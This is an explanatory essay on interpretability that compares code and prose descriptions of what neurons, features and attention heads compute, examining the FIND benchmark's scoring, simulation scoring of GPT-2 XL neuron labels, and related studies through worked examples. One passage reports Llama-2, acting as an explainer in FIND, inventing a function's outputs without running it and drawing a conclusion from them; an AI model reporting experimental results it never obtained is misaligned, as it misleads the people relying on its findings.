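# Code or prose: which description of a learned function is easier to check

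## What a description of a learned function claims, and how it is checked

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are set by training, which adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good enough. Because no programmer chooses the weights, no document states what a given part of the finished network is for. Interpretability researchers try to write that description afterwards. They observe what a part does on many inputs and write down what it seems to compute, either in an ordinary sentence or in code. Both kinds of description can be wrong, and how easily anyone can find the error depends a good deal on which kind it is.

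### Parts of a network as functions

A component is a part of a network that researchers can treat as a function f, which maps an input x to an output f(x). Most of the components they describe are in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. These models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The simplest component is a neuron. For each token it produces a single number, its activation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when this number is positive. Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text, so a one-line description can't capture them. Partly for that reason, researchers also work with sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express the first network's internal activity as a mix of many directions,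 only a few of which are active on any one input. Each direction is a feature, and it also gives one number per token. For each token, an attention head sets how much to draw on each earlier token, so on a text of n tokens, f(x) is an n-by-n table of weights. A whole small network can also count as a component.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) considers components that output a single number, and treats an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the map from input x to output f(x). On this view, a description is a claim about f on every possible input, including those its writer never looked at.

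### Code, prose and a form in between

A program description is executable code, or a formal rule with a fixed meaning, that computes a prediction of the component's output. A prose description states in ordinary language what the component does, and it yields predictions only when a reader applies it. The reader, like the explainer who writes either kind of description, can be a person or a language model. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of known functions, scores both kinds by running the code and giving the prose to a language model.

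Some notations are partly code and partly prose. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines a small formal language for describing features, with elements that match an exact string, the variants of a word, or anything in a category, such as colours. One real feature had a prose label about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". In the new notation, its label is a rule that matches the string 54. That rule is almost a program, although the paper leaves open whether exact-string rules should ignore capital letters. A rule that uses the category element is not a program, because somebody still has to decide whether "salmon" is a colour in a given sentence.

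The study compared the formal notation with two prose methods on features from two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and found it about as accurate. It was also more consistent. Given different samples of the same feature's activity, the explainer produced an identical description 33.6% of the time in the notation, against 12.2% and 0.0% for the prose methods. But a language model judged all the descriptions by reading them, so the study does not compare reading a description with running it as code.

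### An invented example

Suppose a component fires on some numbers and not on others. One explainer writes "fires on years". Another writes a pattern that matches any free-standing four-digit number from 1900 to 2099. (The component and both descriptions are invented.) Here is what each description predicts for five inputs.

| Input | Program: 1900 to 2099 | Prose: "fires on years" |
|---|---|---|
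| "in 1984" | fires | fires |
| "1984 bolts" | fires | silent, since the number counts bolts |
| "753 BC" | silent | fires |
| "2050" | fires | up to the reader: a year, a price or a room |
| "the nineties" | silent | up to the reader: ten years, but no digits |

The program returns an output for each of the five rows, and anyone who runs it gets the same results. The prose determines the output for only three rows. The program therefore has more specificity, meaning it rules out more possible outputs.

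Now suppose the component actually fires on a number only when the surrounding words mark it as a date. It then fires on "in 1984" and "753 BC" but not on the other three inputs. The program is right on two of the five. The prose gives a definite prediction for three inputs and is right on all of them, but the other two predictions depend on the reader. A strict reader who predicts no firing on either gets all five inputs right, while a generous reader who predicts firing on both gets three.

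Two standard scores for a description are precision, the share of its predicted activations that occur, and recall, the share of actual activations that it predicts. The program predicts three activations, of which one occurs, so its precision is 1/3. It predicts one of the two actual activations, so its recall is 1/2. The prose has a recall of 1 with either reader, but its precision depends on the reader, at 1 with the strict one and 1/2 with the generous one.

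Faithfulness is how well a description matches what the component does, both in its outputs and in its effect on the rest of the network. In this example, the program is specific but wrong, and the vaguer prose is closer to the truth. If the component had simply matched digits, the program would have been right on every row and the prose wrong on at least two. Being specific doesn't make a description faithful, but it makes errors hard to miss, because a program that returns "fires" for "1984 bolts" can be interpreted only one way.

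A prose description can leave unclear which inputs it covers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use "years between 2000 and 2003" as their working example and need a footnote to specify that both 2000 and 2003 count. They remark that such explanations "often need their own explanations". Labels actually written by a language model are worse. One of them, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves unclear whether 1995 counts. Another, "years, specifically four-digit years", is specific enough to be shown wrong. Its neuron fired on 1959 in a sentence about Cuba, but failed to fire on 2003 in a sentence about re-entry and was active in a sentence about revamping a website. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition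 of the field, and a label that a sympathetic reader can interpret to fit any result does not meet that requirement.

Huang and colleagues conclude that an existing formalism, such as a programming language, may be the better medium. They note that a restricted, unambiguous English would also need trained readers, so it would lose most of prose's convenience. But some functions are harder to describe in code. English can describe the invented component in a few words, as "a number that the surrounding words mark as a date", but no short pattern captures it, so an explainer who must write code will be tempted to choose a rule that is easier to write.

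### Five steps of checking

A full check has five steps: obtain predictions from the description, choose inputs, score the agreement, test the causal effect, and have a person understand the statement. The first three correspond closely to the choices into which Oikarinen and colleagues divide earlier evaluations of neuron labels. (Their scheme also separates out granularity, that is, whether the score concerns whole texts or single tokens.)

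A program produces predictions when it is run, but a prose description needs a reader to make the predictions, so its score depends on both the description and the reader. Feldhus and Kopf point out that when the reader is a language model, a high score may reflect the model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

The choice of inputs can decide the result. Researchers should use held-out inputs, which the explainer did not see when writing the description, because otherwise a description that only lists its examples scores well. They also need inputs on which the description predicts the neuron will not fire. For "years between 2000 and 2003", Huang and colleagues suggest the four years and strings like "pizza" and "$5.75". These inputs reveal a neuron that fires on everything, or on every number. They would not separate the two invented descriptions above,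 since both predict no firing on "pizza". The input "1984 bolts" separates them, but a random sample of text may contain very few inputs like it.

Precision alone rewards labels that are too narrow, and recall alone rewards labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog, but its recall is only 0.67. The label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. A common procedure, in which people look at the inputs that make a neuron fire hardest and say whether the label fits, measures only recall, so "animal" would pass. A score that combines both errors picks out "pet". One such score is intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs on which the neuron fires as predicted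 by the number on which it fires or is predicted to fire.

None of this involves the rest of the network. A neuron may fire on years even if nothing downstream uses its output, so Huang and colleagues distinguish information the model encodes from information it uses. To test for use, they give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. Then they give it "The year after 2023 is" while forcing the neuron to the recorded value. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001.

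Code can be tested more directly by causal replacement, in which researchers substitute the code's output for the component's own and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) do this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, using Python programs in place of attention heads. A prose description produces no output to insert. Researchers could insert a reader's predictions instead, but a failure might then be the reader's error rather than the description's. Causal tests of either kind are still the exception, and most automated metrics measure only correlation, according to Feldhus and Kopf.

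The last step, which involves a person, is easy to mistake for the others. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the system reached the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case. A person's approval therefore cannot replace the earlier steps. The earlier steps cannot replace a person's judgment either, because a program of several hundred lines might pass every automatic test without helping its reader understand the component.

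### Matching the outputs and matching the mechanism

A description that agrees with its component on every tested input may still fail on other inputs. For example, the two invented descriptions make identical predictions on "in 1984", "in 1962" and "in 2011", and "fires on any digit" would make the same predictions. When the set of possible inputs is small, a researcher can remove this uncertainty by testing them all.

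Even then, the description may not match the network's procedure, because many procedures compute the same function. A component that fires on exactly the numbers from 1900 to 2099 might compare each number with two limits, or it might store two hundred strings. Causal replacement cannot distinguish the two, since any program with the right outputs has the same effect on the rest of the network. This matters more for code than for prose such as "fires on years", because a program has steps, an order and intermediate values that readers can easily mistake for the network's own.

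Jacovi and Goldberg use the stricter standard, defining faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers cannot observe that process directly, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so they rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

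In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every sub-network on its own, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also found an average of 535.8 ways per sub-network to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where they are.

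They also tried the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and testing whether swapping the network's internal states changed its output as each algorithm implied. This causal test is applied inside the component and is stricter than replacing the component's output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements. The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks, and the number of rival explanations fell when they trained one network on several logic gates at once. Whether large language models allow as many rival explanations is unknown. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in those models, where an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

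An older dispute shows how hard it is to settle how a network computes its outputs, even when nobody disputes the outputs themselves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. Such a network assigns a score to each possible answer c and picks the highest. In a method they call Clock, the score is built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a fixed frequency. In another, Pizza, each term is also multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor does not depend on c, so each term still gives the same answer the highest score. But it makes the score of the correct answer vary with the difference between a and b, which distinguishes Pizza from Clock. In one network, after they isolated single frequencies, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores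 and the Clock formula for about 75%. They concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion. They grouped all the neurons belonging to each learned representation and compared the groups across hundreds of circuits. They argue that both designs implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

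## The FIND benchmark: known functions described in code and in prose

In the Clock and Pizza dispute, everyone agreed on which function the networks computed, because the researchers had chosen it before training. For most components of a language model, the function is unknown, so a high score for a description may mean only that the test was easy. Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND to test descriptions against known functions. They wrote 2,275 functions, let language models try inputs and observe the outputs, and then checked the models' descriptions against the functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists FIND among the benchmarks for single steps of interpretability work, in this case writing descriptions. FIND is useful for comparing code with prose because the models described most of the functions in both forms after the same set of experiments.

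### The hidden functions

Of the 2,275 functions, 1,000 take a number and return a number. Most are a single standard operation, such as a straight line, a sine wave or an absolute value, with randomly chosen parameters, and 15% combine two operations by adding or multiplying them. To imitate real components, which are messier than textbook formulas, the researchers added random noise to 15% of the functions, overwrote the outputs of 15% on part of the range, and replaced 15% with small trained networks that only approximate the formulas.

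Another 1,000 functions turn one string of letters into another. About 30% perform one operation, such as reversing the string or putting it in capitals, and the rest chain operations together. One of the paper's examples replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the result, so "apple" becomes "flppa".

The remaining 275 functions, which the paper calls synthetic neural modules, imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to words related to one concept, such as road transport or Greek mythology, and 60 respond to either of two concepts. The other 75 apply a factual relation, such as mapping a country to its capital. Vicuna-13B, an open language model from 2023, carries out all 275 by following instructions in English. For a concept module, Vicuna's instruction is to return 1 if the input is related to the concept and 0 otherwise.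 The module's output is the probability that Vicuna assigns to 1 when it chooses between 1 and 0.

The correct descriptions in FIND take two forms. Nearly all the numeric and string functions are short programs, so a description written as code can match them exactly. A module is an English sentence together with a language model, Vicuna, that reads it, so the sentence alone doesn't determine the outputs. The researchers tested how reliably Vicuna follows its instructions. Across the 140 single concepts, the average output was 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. But the module for hiking gave only 0.38 to words linked to hiking, and one for "the relationship of an element to its class" gave 0.71 to unrelated words. For those modules, even the official description only roughly describes what the function does.

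None of these functions is part of a larger network, so FIND can test whether a description predicts outputs but not whether it captures a component's causal effect. Schwettmann and colleagues regard success on FIND as necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretability.

### How FIND scores each form

The explainers were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2. In the main setting, each worked as an agent that chose inputs, ran the hidden function on them and used the results to decide what to try next. GPT-4 averaged about four rounds of this before writing its description. The prompt required both a prose description and Python code for numeric and string functions, but only prose for the modules.

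For a numeric function f and the explainer's code g, Schwettmann and colleagues calculate a normalized mean squared error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs x from −128 to 128. The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the average squared size of the true output, so code that always returns zero scores 1. Anything below 0.1 counts as a success. For a string function, they run the code on ten test strings and require exactly the right output. (The paper leaves open whether one mismatch fails the function or only lowers its score.)

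FIND scores the prose with "unit tests", which here are multiple-choice questions rather than code that runs a program and checks the result. A language model receives the description and three input-output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other FIND functions of the same type, and chooses the pair that fits the description. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the pairs might be Germany/Berlin, Germany/Europe and ruby/red. For a concept module, the model instead chooses which of three words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", the module should respond to. Each function gets ten questions, and its score is the share that the model answers correctly.

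The table shows which test applies to which functions, with GPT-4's success rates when it chose all its own inputs.

| Functions | Number | Code score | Prose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | 0.33 | prose written, not scored |
| String | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Concept modules | 200 | no code written | 0.56 |
| Relation modules | 75 | no code written | 0.78 |

The string functions have both a code score and a prose score, but the numeric functions have only a code score and the modules only a prose score. Any overall figure therefore has to mix the two tests, including the paper's headline result that the best agent fails to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

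### Why 0.23 for code and 0.82 for prose are not comparable

On the string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its prose. It wrote both descriptions of a function at the end of the same session, so better evidence for the prose can't explain the difference. The two tests have very different requirements, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 understood most of the functions and could explain them in English but not in Python.

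The prose test has a higher floor. A reader who ignores the description and picks at random gets a third of the questions right, while code that has nothing to do with the function almost never produces the right string. A standard correction for guessing assumes that the reader either knows the answer, in a share k of the questions, or picks at random. Then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.82, which gives k ≈ 0.73. The same correction takes GPT-3.5's prose score on strings from 0.66 to 0.49, against 0.13 for its code. (These corrected figures are own arithmetic, not the paper's.)

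One third is the floor only if the reader can't spot the true pair without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, argues that a score is evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that never reads the description, and shows that some widely used test sets for feature labels fail this condition. FIND has no such control, but its weakest explainers come close to providing one. Llama-2 often made up a function's outputs without running it. Given a module for journalism, it reported invented scores for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" and concluded that the module responded to physical objects. Llama-2's prose descriptions of string functions scored 0.33, which is the floor. So on strings the unit test does catch worthless descriptions, and the reader doesn't seem to be finding the answer without a useful one.

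It is much worse at catching incomplete ones. Take the function that turns "apple" into "flppa", and suppose that an explainer notices the reversal but misses the change of letter. Its code returns "elppa" and fails, as it will on nearly every other string. Its prose, "reverses the word", goes to a reader who has to choose between three outputs for "apple". If the distractors are "APPLE" and "BPPLE", which two other functions in the paper produce, the reader will pick "flppa" without hesitation, although "flppa" isn't what the description predicts. It only has to be closer than the alternatives. The explainer made the same mistake in both forms, and only the code pays for it. (The paper supplies the three outputs; the combination is an illustration.)

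Schwettmann and colleagues recognise this, and attribute the higher scores on strings to the unit test being more forgiving of vague descriptions and small inaccuracies. The exact-match test is also stricter than the instructions. The prompt for string functions asked only for a simple account that covers most of what the function does, and for Python code that approximates it, so an explainer that did exactly this could still score zero.

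A fair comparison would test code and prose the same way. The researchers could have run each program on the inputs in the multiple-choice questions and picked the pair whose output came closest to the program's. "Elppa" shares four of its five letters with "flppa", so the incomplete code would pass as easily as the incomplete prose. Or they could have had a reader write out the exact string that each prose description implies. FIND includes neither test, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.73 comes from the form of the description and how much from the test. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference, since GPT-4 could have understood a function and described it correctly in English but made an error when programming it. These scores can't distinguish that case from one where a vague description happened to pass.

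### How much of the prose score belongs to the reader

The paper includes a test of the readers. Each reader got the function's true description instead of an explainer's, so a perfect reader would answer every question correctly.

| Functions described | Untuned Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.345 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.956 |
| Concepts | 0.390 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
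| Relations | 0.400 | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.998 |

A perfect description of a string function scores 0.345 when untuned Vicuna reads it, barely better than a random guess. GPT-3.5 reads descriptions of concepts nearly as well as GPT-4 does, but it scores only 0.68 on strings, below the 0.82 that GPT-4's own, imperfect descriptions received with a better reader. A prose score for a string function is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model read the description.

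Schwettmann and colleagues used the tuned version of Vicuna for all the published scores. GPT-4 was also a strong reader, but it was expensive, and its maker could withdraw it, which would make the results impossible to reproduce. They tuned Vicuna on 30,000 simulated unit tests, which they built from true descriptions of all the string functions and modules in FIND. GPT-4 had written those descriptions after seeing each function's code.

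Tuning the reader solves the problem of weak reading but creates others. The reader was trained on correct descriptions of every function later used to test explainers, so it may fill gaps in a vague description with what it learned in training. It was also trained on descriptions in GPT-4's style, which might favour GPT-4 as an explainer. For the modules, the reader was tuned from the same model that carries out the functions, so the two may treat the same words as "related to" a concept. The paper doesn't test the tuned reader on functions outside its training data, so the size of these effects is unknown.

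The researchers did check the reader against people, and the agreement is good. They took 25 functions from each of the two module types and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to answer the same multiple-choice questions, with three workers for each. Given true descriptions, the workers got 0.975 on concepts and 0.968 on relations, so people can do the task. Given GPT-4's descriptions, they scored them at 0.708 on concepts, where the tuned reader gave 0.660, and at 0.700 on relations, where it gave 0.715. Function by function, the two sets of scores rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.89. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that people and the reader put the functions in exactly the same order.)

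That is decent evidence that the tuned reader can replace people on these questions, but it doesn't show that the questions are hard enough, because a person who reads "reverses the word" would choose "flppa" too. The researchers also left string functions out of the human study, saying they might require expertise or computational tools. So nobody compared the reader with human judges on string functions, the only category that has scores for both code and prose.

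### Road transport, and the trouble with near misses

An alternative to the multiple-choice test is to have a language model grade how well the explainer's description matches the true one. Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. It treated "selective for inputs related to road transportation" and "selective for inputs related to transportation" as descriptions of the same function, although only the second covers ships and aircraft. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same statement with an exception for South America. Two descriptions can share most of their words and still differ on many inputs, and a grader that compares only the wording never has to check those inputs.

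The unit test does use actual inputs, and the researchers found it more sensitive to small differences of this kind. Its sensitivity in a given case depends on the distractors. If the hidden concept is road transport and the description is just "transport", the reader will go wrong only when a distractor is also a form of transport, such as "airplane". Of the other 139 single concepts in FIND, about six would supply such words: air transport, rail transport, aircraft, airports, sailing and spacecraft. If the two distractors come from these 139 concepts at random, at least one will be a problem in roughly 8.5% of the questions. The reader still has a 50% chance of guessing right on those questions, so the overbroad description's score would fall by only about 0.04. These figures are rough estimates, not results from the paper. A test that took its distractors from neighbouring concepts would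 be far stricter with the same ten questions.

The paper includes GPT-4's full session with the road transport module, which shows how a prose description can fail to fit the evidence it is based on. GPT-4 found high outputs for "car" (0.98), "bus" (0.98) and "motorcycle" (0.95), and almost nothing for "airplane", "boat" or "helicopter". "Bicycle" got 0.41 and "train" only 0.13. GPT-4 concluded that the function "is selective for ground transportation vehicles". A reader who took this literally would wrongly expect a high output for "train". A more charitable reader would infer from GPT-4's examples, which were cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters, that it meant road vehicles. The description doesn't account for the middling output for "bicycle", and the unit test doesn't require it to, since the reader only chooses a word and never predicts a number.

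### Exceptions that the explainer never found

Fifty of the 75 relation modules contain a deliberate exception. One of them maps countries to capitals but returns "undefined" for any country in South America. These modules test specificity well, because a description that omits the exception is wrong. GPT-4 almost always missed the exception, and its descriptions of these modules were very similar to its descriptions of the plain versions.

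The scores hardly show this. Only two of the ten questions for such a function use an input from the exception, such as Peru or Argentina. An explainer that states the main rule but misses the exception can still get the other eight right, and its expected score is about 0.87 if the reader guesses on the remaining two. Over all 75 relation modules, an explainer that got every main rule right and missed every exception would average about 0.91 (own arithmetic, again assuming the reader guesses). GPT-4's best result on relations in any setting was 0.92. A reader may do better than guessing, since "Peru, undefined" at least begins with a country. The modules with exceptions scored slightly higher than those without, which Schwettmann and colleagues attribute to the test's leniency. They suggest adding more questions from the exceptional region.

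Explainers often miss an exception because they never test an input that would reveal it, and writing the description in code wouldn't have helped. An explainer that never tries a South American country will leave the exception out of a Python program as well as out of a sentence. GPT-4 tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a module that responds only to arachnids or to the *New York Times*. When the researchers gave it ten starting words for each function, two of them relevant and eight not, its score on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89, whether or not it could then run further experiments. On relations, the experiments did help, and GPT-4 scored 0.74 from the starting examples alone, 0.78 from its own inputs alone, and 0.92 with both.

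The code test for numeric functions has a similar weakness. When FIND overwrites a function on a bounded interval, the interval is 5 to 20 units long, at most 8% of the range on which the code is tested. A program that ignores the interval is wrong only there, so its average error will often stay below the threshold of 0.1.

### A program that misplaces the step and still passes

Running a program exposes its errors, but an automatic score can average them away again, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The hidden function is

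f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth step that rises from −1 to 1. Multiplying it by −4.5 and shifting it gives a function that stays at 9.7 on the left, falls steeply around x = 5.7 and stays at 0.7 on the right.

GPT-4 found this function's two flat levels, then ran the function on every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop. The results showed the drop clearly, with 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7. Yet GPT-4 wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0. Its code returns 9.7 up to x = −6, then 9.7 − 9((x + 6)/6)² up to x = 0, and 0.7 after that.

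| x | True output | Output of GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At x = 0 the code is wrong by 9, the full height of the step. GPT-4 had seen the correct value there, 9.69995, in its first experiment. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is not fully accurate. By their threshold, though, it is a success. (The arithmetic that follows is own work and not the paper's.)

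The average over the range is an integral divided by the length of the range, and the length cancels out of the ratio, so it's enough to compare two integrals. Between −6 and 0 the true output is almost exactly 9.7, the error is 9((x + 6)/6)², and the integral of its square is 6 × 81/5 = 97.2. From 0 to 128 the code returns 0.7 while the function is still high until about x = 6, and the squared error there integrates to 423.7. The total is 520.9. The denominator is the integral of f(x)² from −128 to 128, which comes to 12,601.7. Most of that is the long stretch on the left, where the output is 9.7 and its square is about 94. The normalized error is therefore

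520.9 / 12,601.7 ≈ 0.041,

less than half of the permitted 0.1.

The code passes because its errors lie in a strip about 13 units wide, in a range of 256. A much less accurate program could also pass. One that jumped from 9.7 to 0.7 at a single point would pass with the jump anywhere from about −10 to 21, although the real drop is at 5.7. A passing score may be good enough for someone who wants to know roughly what the function looks like, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the function switches, which is the most interesting thing about a step.

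The result also depends on how far the function's outputs are from zero, because the denominator of the normalized error measures that distance and not how much the outputs vary. If we subtract 5.2 from both the function and the code, every error stays the same, but the true outputs become about 4.5 and −4.5, and the normalized error rises to 0.101, a narrow fail. A function far from zero is therefore easier to pass. Even a program that ignores x and always returns the function's average passes whenever that average is more than three times the standard deviation of the outputs. For example, the program "always return 20" has a normalized error of 0.03 on a sine wave of amplitude 5 around a level of 20, though it does not describe the wave. FIND draws the scale and offset of its numeric functions at random from −30 to 30, so such cases are possible in the benchmark. Dividing by the variance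 of the outputs would remove the problem, and would also turn GPT-4's step function into a narrow fail.

The prose that came with GPT-4's code repeated the code's error, with the same numbers. It described a value of 9.7 up to −6, a noisy decline between −6 and 0, and a value of 0.7 above 0. (The function has no noise.) FIND doesn't score prose for numeric functions, but a reader with the data could have refuted this description at x = 0 as quickly as the code. Prose that gives numbers can be nearly as specific as a program. This description would probably have done very well on the unit test, though, since nearly all inputs between −128 and 128 lie on one of the flat parts, where it is right.

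### Code-only tests since 2023

All the explainers in these results date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published FIND scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so it's unknown whether the gap between code and prose on the string functions has narrowed. The weaknesses of the two tests don't depend on the model, because a better explainer would be wrong less often but a vague sentence would still pass as easily as before.

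Later work has made the test for code stricter. In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) hid 1,114 Python functions from language-model agents, which had to reconstruct each one from its inputs and outputs. An agent started with ten examples and could see up to 30 in all. When it submitted a program, two automatic tools searched for an input on which the program and the hidden function gave different outputs. If they found one, the agent received it as a counterexample. The agent could use this check twice. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, and GPT-4o on 28.7%. These figures can't be compared with FIND's 0.23, because the functions and the standard for passing are different. Such a search would probably expose a program with its step in the wrong place, since any input between 0 and 5 reveals the error.

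CodeARC doesn't score prose, but it includes a small experiment on how much prose helps an explainer. In one version of the task, the agents could see the hidden function's real name, such as "is_palindrome". In the other, every function had the same neutral name. All 18 models did better with the real names, and o3-mini rose from 52.7% to 59.5%. A name like "is_palindrome" is a two-word prose description. It doesn't specify how the function handles capital letters or an empty string, but it narrows down the programs to consider, and the explainer can settle the remaining details by running them.

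Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, improved on the CodeARC agent by choosing queries more carefully. They have a language model propose many candidates that fit the examples so far, then query the hidden function on the input whose output should best distinguish them. This raised accuracy on most of the models they tried, by up to 22 percentage points. The method relies on running every candidate on every possible query, which takes little compute when the candidates are programs. With prose descriptions, a reader would have to apply each one to each input, and some of the reported disagreements would come from the reader's mistakes.

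## Prose descriptions of neurons, tested by predicting their activity

Schwettmann and colleagues could compare the explainer's sentences with correct descriptions of the functions in FIND, but nobody has a correct description of a real neuron. A good sentence should still help a reader predict when the neuron fires on new text. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used this idea to score descriptions automatically in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. Later researchers made the test harder or made it need less compute, but they too had explainers write prose rather than code. Their results therefore show how well prose holds up when tested, and are only indirect evidence about code.

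### Simulation scoring, step by step

The explainer, GPT-4, receives a few excerpts of text on which the neuron was especially active, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short sentence about what the neuron fires on. A second copy of GPT-4, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, acts as the reader. It receives the sentence and some other text, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

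The test text for each neuron consists of five excerpts containing tokens on which the neuron is most active and five random excerpts. In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may not represent their activity.

Suppose a neuron fires on years and, more weakly, on decades, and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "four-digit years". The reader uses this description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of the phrase "in 1984 and the nineties", treating each word as one token. The actual activations x and the predictions y both happen to average 2.

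| Word | Actual x | Predicted y | x − 2 | y − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 1984 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| nineties | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The correlation is the sum of the products, 40, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The squares of the fourth column add up to 32 and those of the fifth to 80, so

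r = 40 / √(32 × 80) ≈ 0.79.

The description missed "nineties", one of the two words on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 1/2, yet it scores 0.79. Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations, and "nineties" is a weak one. If the reader had also predicted 10 for "nineties", the score would have been 0.97. In a longer excerpt, with 59 more words on which the neuron doesn't fire and the reader predicts that it won't, the same description scores 0.83.

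### Scores for GPT-2 XL

In their announcement, OpenAI's researchers reported that the vast majority of neurons had descriptions that scored poorly, though over 1,000 had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. They said most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Scores were even lower in later layers, and they dropped sharply for models larger than GPT-2 XL.

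Bills and colleagues knew that a description might help GPT-4 predict activations without meaning anything to a person, for example if the two copies of the model shared a private code. To check this, they asked people which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

They also proposed a causal test, which inserts the reader's predictions into the network in place of the neuron's real activations. Let m(x) be the network's predictions for the next token on text x, and let D measure how far apart two sets of predictions are. The ablation score is

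1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))],

where n = s(x) means that the reader's predictions replace neuron n, and n = μ means that the neuron's own average replaces it. If the average shifts the network's output by 0.020 and the reader's predictions shift it by 0.015, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the sentence was no more use than a constant.

Bills and colleagues considered this the best measure, but it needs a lot of computation, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) cites a later attempt, with "mostly negative results", to replace sparse autoencoder features with activations that a reader predicted from prose descriptions.

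### Reading the sentence as a literal claim

Huang and colleagues tested the best of these descriptions, using a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored 0.8 or more (about the top 0.6%). They interpreted each description literally, to mean that the neuron fires on every input that mentions the concept and on no others. A description is therefore wrong if the neuron doesn't fire on an input that mentions the concept, or if it fires on one that doesn't mention it.

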